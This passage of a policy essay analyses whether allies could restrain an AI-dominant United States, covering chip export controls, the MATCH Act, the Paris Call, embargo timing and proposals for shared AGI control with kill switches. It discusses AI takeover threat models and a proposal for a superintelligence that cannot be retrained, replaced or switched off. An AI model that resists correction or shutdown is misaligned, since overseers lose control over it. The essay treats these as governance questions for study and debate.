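Allied protests may have contributed to the reversal, but the administration had enough other reasons for it. More than 170 technology executives had signed an open letter warning that the ban deprived cyber defenders of their strongest tools. The ban also locked Anthropic's foreign employees out of the models they were helping to build, and AI Frontiers predicted on 19 June that the government would have to back down partly for that reason. Allies were also not the first to regain access, which is hard to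 explain if their complaints caused the reversal.

Allies' access remained uncertain after the ban ended. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Anthropic's next version, Mythos 5.1, before release, and the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no access to it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is unclear whether Washington was involved. Keegan McBride, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, sees the episode as a sign that the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

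### Bargaining over chips and chip machines

Allies have bargained hardest over exports to China. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese companies, and it has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Both countries introduced controls in 2023. CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* contains a translation of the Dutch rules, which require companies to get a licence before exporting certain machines.

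In October 2023 the United States also imposed its own restrictions on two older ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i, without waiting for Dutch agreement. The Dutch government matched its licensing rules to these restrictions in September 2024, according to the South China Morning Post. A state with a monopoly over a technology that the United States needed thus adopted an American rule about it.

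The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties proposed in Congress in April 2026, would require allies to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. If they did not, the United States would control their companies' exports itself. The bill would also stop companies from repairing and updating machines already in Chinese factories. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to 9 billion dollars of its sales are at risk.

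Dutch ministers have opposed the bill mainly by lobbying:

- In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), answered questions from members of parliament, who asked how he was working with other affected allies.
- On 23 June, Sterling and Alper, in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*, reported that a Dutch minister had raised the government's concerns in Washington with lawmakers and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.
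- On 25 November Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls.
- Two days later Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

EU trade commissioner Maros Sefcovic also objected, and Jetten repeated his criticism on 2 December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese state media have an interest in publicising disputes between the United States and its allies, but other outlets have reported similar Dutch objections. The bill had not become law by early December.

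In the remarks reported, none of these officials threatened to keep ASML's machines from American customers. They wanted ASML to remain free to sell to China, not to restrain American AI. The Netherlands was also cooperating with Washington. Tom's Hardware reports that the country joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the chip supply chain. It also reports that the United States had approved the sale of some high-end Nvidia chips to China in 2026. That approval weakens Washington's case for asking allies to give up their own sales there.

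Dutch and Japanese law may limit what the two governments can concede. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that neither can unilaterally control equipment outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports with both civilian and military uses. This seems too strong, because the Dutch controls of 2023 were national measures. But Dutch and Japanese officials would clearly rather agree on rules with other countries than accept them from Washington, and both want to avoid Chinese retaliation.

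Taiwan refused an American request more bluntly in the autumn of 2025, when Lutnick proposed that half of the chips the United States needed be made on American soil. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said publicly that Taiwan would not agree to such a split. Taiwan was protecting its own position, since its importance to the world's chip supply gives other countries a reason to help defend it. But TSMC was already making advanced chips in Arizona, and each new factory there reduces what Taiwan could withhold.

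### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris. The French presidency's text is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

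The signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish non-sensitive findings. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies would share warnings about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

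This was less than consultation, as the nuclear alliance uses the term. It promised allied governments information about some risks, but not that anyone would hear their views before a company built or released a model. The declaration does not mention chips. Japan and the Netherlands both signed it, and neither made its supply of machines or materials depend on what the developers promised.

Even the promise of information depends partly on Washington, because American companies agreed to it but their government did not. Conner thinks the unpublished American framework might forbid sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, companies might be unable to support some of the outside evaluation they endorsed in Paris.

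### Substitutes for American models

An ally that can get a good enough model elsewhere has less to fear from an American cut-off. Marcin Jerzewski of the European Values Center for Security Policy told Al Jazeera that Paris-based Mistral is the only major European developer competing with the leading American companies. Catching up would be expensive. AI Frontiers estimates that Meta will invest 125 billion dollars in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and says Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

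European governments have begun to reduce their dependence in other ways. In April 2026 German media reported that Germany's armed forces would not give contracts to Palantir, an American data analysis company, because they worried about private access to national data. Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said after the June ban that countries should treat AI as part of their sovereignty, as they had treated nuclear power.

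Chinese models are closer to the best American ones. Companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights (the numbers set during training) of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. In June 2026, AI Frontiers described the open-source alternatives to the leading American models as only months behind. Many businesses already choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough for the task.

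Washington can do little to stop allies from using open-weight models. The American framework leaves these models alone (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), and a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). So neither the United States nor China could switch off a copy that a French ministry was running on its own computers.

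These models also give allies some leverage, because American officials do not want them to switch to Chinese technology. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model, and that broad or unpredictable restrictions could push allies towards China or towards building their own models.

But the open models only partly free a government from depending on the United States. A gap of some months matters little for translating documents but could matter a great deal for finding software flaws before an attacker does. A government also needs powerful chips to run the models on a large scale, and most of the chips it could buy would be Nvidia's, whose export Washington can block.

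## Whether allies could restrain an AI-dominant state

In the disputes of 2026, Washington still had a reason to keep its allies on its side, because China was a serious competitor in AI. An AI-dominant state, one so far ahead that no rival or group of rivals could soon match it, might not have that reason. The United States has declared AI dominance as an aim. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for it, and compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising economies pulled away from the rest.

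No state is AI-dominant today, so any comparison with the nuclear cases is hypothetical. The United States leads by much more in computing power than in the quality of its models. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Chinese chips has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but the best Chinese models are only months behind.

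### Territory and machines

The American war plan of 1950 depended on British airfields, but an AI-dominant United States would need much less foreign territory. Its largest data centres are at home, and a model running in Tennessee can serve an American officer anywhere. Cloud companies must also keep government and military data inside the United States or on Defense Department bases unless they have special permission, according to researchers quoted in Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026).

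Allied territory would still matter for some uses of AI. If American commanders used AI to choose targets for aircraft, the aircraft would need runways and permission to cross other countries' airspace, as American aircraft did for the 1986 raid on Libya. Cyberattacks, surveillance and propaganda would not require runways or overflight permission.

The United States mainly needs chips and chipmaking machines from its allies, and it needs them long before it uses the resulting AI. A host government can close an airfield in the middle of a crisis, but the Dutch government has no practical way to take back a chip already in use in Tennessee. A Dutch refusal would stop only future deliveries. Attlee reached Washington four days after Truman's press conference, and a chip embargo that began that late would have no effect until the crisis was over.

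### How long a refusal would take to work

A simple example shows how much depends on timing. Suppose the Netherlands, Germany and Japan stop supplying machines, parts and engineers to every factory that makes chips for the United States. The allies have leverage only if the United States runs short before it can replace them. The example rests on three assumptions:

- The factories keep up their output for one year with the machines and parts they already have, and then stop.
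- Until then, American computing power triples every year. The world's stock of AI computing power did so in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.
- The United States needs ten years to replace the suppliers if AI gives it little help, five years if AI doubles the pace of the work, and two years if AI makes it five times faster.

The ten-year figure comes from China's experience. In 2018, Washington began pressing the Dutch to block sales of the most advanced machines to China. China now has a prototype and aims to make working chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The prototype alone took six years of state-led investment (Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?*). Much of the chipmaking technology,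 including part of ASML's, is already American, so ten years is probably too long an estimate for the United States.

When the shortage begins depends on the United States' goal. If it is racing a rival, it needs its computing power to keep growing, so it runs short as soon as new chips stop arriving. A year later it has a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If it is already dominant, it may only need to keep its existing chips running. If it can manage until it has lost half of its computing power, the shortage begins at that point.

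How soon that happens depends on how long chips last. SpaceDaily reports that some critics of the AI industry say two or three years, while Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six. It also cites a Meta study that found 9 per cent of chips failing each year. If 9 per cent of the remaining chips fail each year, half are gone after about 7.3 years.

If every chip instead lasts a fixed number of years, half the stock is gone slightly less than one lifespan after deliveries stop. A stock that triples every year doubles about every 7.6 months, so half of it is less than 7.6 months old at that point. With three-year chips, the older half wears out about 2.4 years later. The table adds the first year, when the factories are still working, and shows how long the shortage would last before the United States replaced its suppliers.

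| What the United States needs | Shortage begins after | Length if replacement takes 10 years | If 5 years | If 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth, to win a race | 1 year | 9 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Half its computing power, three-year chips | 3.4 years | 6.6 years | 1.6 years | None |
| Half its computing power, six-year chips | 6.4 years | 3.6 years | None | None |
| Half its computing power, 9 per cent failing each year | 8.3 years | 1.7 years | None | None |

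Allies could seriously harm a state that was still racing for AI dominance, but they could do much less to one that had already achieved it, unless its chips wore out quickly.

The three-year estimate of chip lifespan is probably too low. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to an anonymous Google engineer whom an investor quoted on Twitter. In Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, over 95 per cent of the best-cooled chips survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from just over 60 per cent to more than 90 per cent, depending on a chip's position. Newer chips use more power and may fail sooner. But Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that owners also retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. That reason would disappear if no newer chips were arriving.

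If the United States had stockpiled enough machines and parts for three years, instead of the one year assumed, every shortage would begin two years later. A racing state that needed five years to replace its suppliers would then be short for two years instead of four. If Taiwan and South Korea also withheld finished chips and memory, the shortage would begin a year earlier, though both have strong reasons not to.

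The allies would also have to sustain the embargo. If chips last six years, the allies would have to give up their American sales for more than six years before a dominant United States lost half its computing power. An elected government seems very unlikely to hold out that long.

### The danger to hosts

Allies in the 1950s feared American nuclear use mainly because they expected Soviet bombs in return. Countries that host AI facilities have already come under attack. In early March 2026, during the US-Iran war, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, disrupting banking, payments and deliveries across the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the attacks were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a war.

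Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was a target because such centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. It is not known whether the Gulf sites handled any of this work, and the rule on storing military data suggests that they may not have. If they did not, the two countries suffered for American operations that the data centres on their soil had no part in.

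Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that if one superpower came close to using AI to gain a monopoly on power, others would sabotage its projects, and that this threat would deter all of them from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect attackers to start with spying, then use insiders to tamper with training data or chip factories. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and perhaps a wider war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists destroying chip supply chains among the most extreme steps.

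Both works are mainly about the rivals themselves. But a Chinese government that wanted to stop American AI could target the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea that the United States depends on, which are much closer to China than data centres in Tennessee. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise governments to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would not endanger residents. Taiwan cannot easily move its existing chip factories away from its cities.

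Allied governments would therefore have reason to object if American behaviour made such attacks more likely. But the danger is much smaller than the one Britain faced in 1955, when officials expected hydrogen bombs to kill 12 million people. Losing its chip factories would ruin Taiwan's economy, but sabotage by hackers or insiders might kill nobody, so the public might put less pressure on its government to object. Most of the data centres are in the United States, so an American president would have to fear for his own country first, as presidents did once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. He would need less persuasion from allies to be careful.

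### Whether Washington would still need allies

American officials put up with allied objections in the 1950s because they might have to fight the Soviet Union. Without that enemy, Eisenhower would have had little reason to worry about losing the "outposts" of American defence. In AI, the United States needs allied help against China. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, bases its advice in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* on this need. It thinks it is unclear whether the United States or China will first develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so it advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States in return for access to the best AI.

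This advice would stop working if the United States became dominant. China would no longer threaten it, and allies could no longer demand concessions in return for their help. Forethought expects middle powers to have less leverage the further ahead the United States gets.

An AI-dominant state might also stop needing allies economically. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that if AI and robots could do nearly all work, the largest economy would eventually produce almost everything. Most countries have grown at a roughly constant rate, so the gaps between them have stayed in proportion. With AI and robots, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. Growth would then keep speeding up, and the largest economy would pull further ahead.

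One of several objections the essay considers is that other countries could trade with one another and grow as a bloc, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70 per cent.

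Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs, and the essay uses ASML as its example. Forethought answers that even if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output, and would soon recover if its economy were doubling every year or faster. This is a serious problem for allies who hope to use their chokepoints, because the leader might accept a few bad years in exchange for permanent economic dominance.

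Forethought finds a third objection more convincing, which is that other countries could copy the leader's technology and American companies would want to help them. A German manufacturer might pay an American company for AI that showed its workers how to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid much profitable trade. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies outgrow authoritarian countries as a bloc, and the allies would then share the gains.

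A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* doubts that copying would last. If AI did all the research, hardly anyone would know the secrets or be able to leak them, and there would be no way to place a human spy. Even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* similarly concludes that if the best AI also makes the fastest improvements to AI, the leader's advantage can only grow.

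These arguments depend on AI speeding up growth far beyond anything on record, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. Even if growth did accelerate that much, the leader would need chips while it was pulling ahead. Allies could withhold them, but only if they recognised early enough what was happening.

### Secrecy and speed

Truman's press conference alarmed London within hours because everyone knew what an atomic bomb did and that the United States would be responsible for using it. AI gives allies fewer clear moments to object. Kahn notes that several news organisations reported that the American military used Claude during the strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. An ally that wanted a say before the United States used AI would first have to define what counts as a use. That could be every list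 of targets or only the first, and officers might consult a model hundreds of times a day. The promise NATO allies received at Athens in 1962 covered nuclear use but not alerts, and much military use of AI is more like an alert.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a country might take over others using only AI surveillance and propaganda, without a clear moment when anyone could tell what was going on. He is explaining why nuclear weapons might fail to deter such a takeover, but an ally would have the same difficulty deciding when to protest.

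Amodei wants governments to create an international taboo against the worst uses of AI, including mass surveillance and mass propaganda. The nuclear taboo grew partly because the bomb went unused year after year. Governments already use AI every day, so a taboo would have to single out particular uses that people found abhorrent.

Some steps are easier to see. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that satellites could easily spot a huge AI project in the American desert. Allies could therefore ask to be consulted before a company trained a model above a certain size, instead of before each use. This would be a little like Japan's ban on nuclear warheads, which worked best for weapons that would have had to be kept on Japanese soil. But the United States never accepted that the ban covered warships calling at Japanese ports, and a copy of a model is much easier to hide than a warhead.

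Allies might also have very little time. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if thousands of AI systems did AI research at many times human speed, even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of AI development into a year. If allies took a year to agree on their demands, the leading state might by then be able to ignore them. Building chipmaking machines requires physical factories and tests, so it would probably take longer to speed up, and allies' control of those machines might outlast their other sources of leverage.

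### A coalition led by the United States

Amodei proposes that the United States and other democracies lead in AI together. He argues that if they achieved predominance, they could defend themselves against authoritarian governments and limit how those governments used AI. He would refuse to sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to China, and calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. The policy would depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, so those governments could ask for something in return while the coalition was still building its lead.

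The allies' position would weaken if the plan succeeded. Once China had fallen far behind, Washington would need Dutch export controls less and, as the coalition's strongest member, could decide alone how to use its lead. Amodei recognises that democracies might abuse AI too. He wants firm limits on what they do to their own people, and he fears having too few "fingers on the button".

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole strategy as fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) starts from the beliefs that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If those beliefs are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, a race would make war between great powers more likely, and even the winner might lose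 its democracy or control of its AI.

Such a race would revive allies' fear of entrapment, because they could be drawn into a war over data centres they did not own. It would also give them a better chance of being heard. In the nuclear cases, allied objections mattered most when American officials had doubts of their own. An official who feared losing control of superintelligence might welcome a Dutch or Japanese request to slow down, but one who feared only China would probably resent it.

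Amodei argues that democracies can protect themselves from an autocracy's AI only with comparably powerful AI of their own. But his case for racing assumes a close rival, and the United States would have much less reason to hurry if it were already far ahead.

### Votes in a shared project

Other proposals would give allies a formal say. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its proposal on Intelsat, the international organisation that the United States and other countries founded to run communications satellites. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

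Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The founders would ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project. Taiwan would not be a founder, because including it might make China less willing to join. The main manufacturer of AI chips would therefore have no founding vote.

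The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Other countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, and the rest would be for sale in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so Washington could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders together would have 67 per cent, just over the two thirds required.

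This would be a right of consent, and a stronger one than Britain had under the Quebec Agreement. That agreement relied on a secret promise. The project would back its rules with physical safeguards:

- Half of its data centres would be outside the United States.
- Leaders of all the founding countries could use kill switches to shut the data centres down.
- Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

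The United States seems unlikely to let allies restrain its use of AI. In 1947, senators objected even to consulting Britain about the bomb. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, sees no way that an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. Intelsat is a weak precedent for giving up such control. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control for the good publicity of an international body. It would be giving up far more in AI, and good publicity would hardly be enough.

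Forethought thinks Washington might agree to share control in order to split costs, attract foreign talent and secure its chip supply. It also lists threats allies could make, including an embargo on chips and machines, a ban on American AI products and even attacks on data centres. It admits that many of these are far outside current politics, but argues that governments would behave differently if they expected to lose all their power to whoever built AGI first. American leaders would also have to believe that AGI was near, and they might then be least willing to share control.

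A shared project might also make things worse for countries outside it. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that other countries could check a single leading state by threatening war or withholding parts for chipmaking. They would find it harder to check a group of governments that controlled the whole supply chain.

### Joint action by middle powers

Middle powers could also try to bargain without American consent. Forethought suggests that they supply chips in exchange for access to the best AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They would need a credible alternative if Washington refused, and the only one Forethought can find is selling chips and equipment to China. Later they could demand kill switches on American data centres, in case the United States broke the deal once it had superintelligence.

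A weak ally can sometimes win promises if its protector fears losing it. But a threat to turn to China is only useful while China can compete with the United States. An AI-dominant United States could ignore the threat, and governments that relied on American troops would find it dangerous to make at any time.

Forethought also proposes that if the United States seems about to dominate the world, middle powers should insist that American superintelligence be built to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought concedes that this would bind the United States only if no later government could retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off, which would mean permanently handing it military and political power. Americans might reasonably think that insane, and other countries would have great difficulty checking that the United States had done it.

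A more forceful plan, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes a treaty to stop any country from building superintelligence. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. If a country continued dangerous research, they would jointly escalate from sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. According to the paper, even isolation might not be enough once a superpower believed that superintelligence was within reach.

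Leicht thinks plans of this kind would collapse, because they offer no way to back out and each member could gain a great deal by making its own deal with Washington. One willing government can undo a common refusal, as Portugal did during the 1973 airlift. A chokepoint reduces the need for a coalition. ASML has no competitor that could take its place, so the Netherlands could withhold the company's most advanced machines without allies, but it would then face American retaliation alone.

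Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China and should not try to become self-sufficient. It recommends the more modest aim of having enough bargaining power to keep their dependence from turning into subordination. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge similarly suggests small coalitions that cooperate on particular parts of AI. These measures might protect a country's access to AI, but they are not designed to stop Washington from using its own.

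Leicht thinks middle powers should concentrate on their defences against AI misuse and on their economies. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development. He calls using it "economically suicidal", but thinks some governments might do it anyway if the next few years go badly enough for them.
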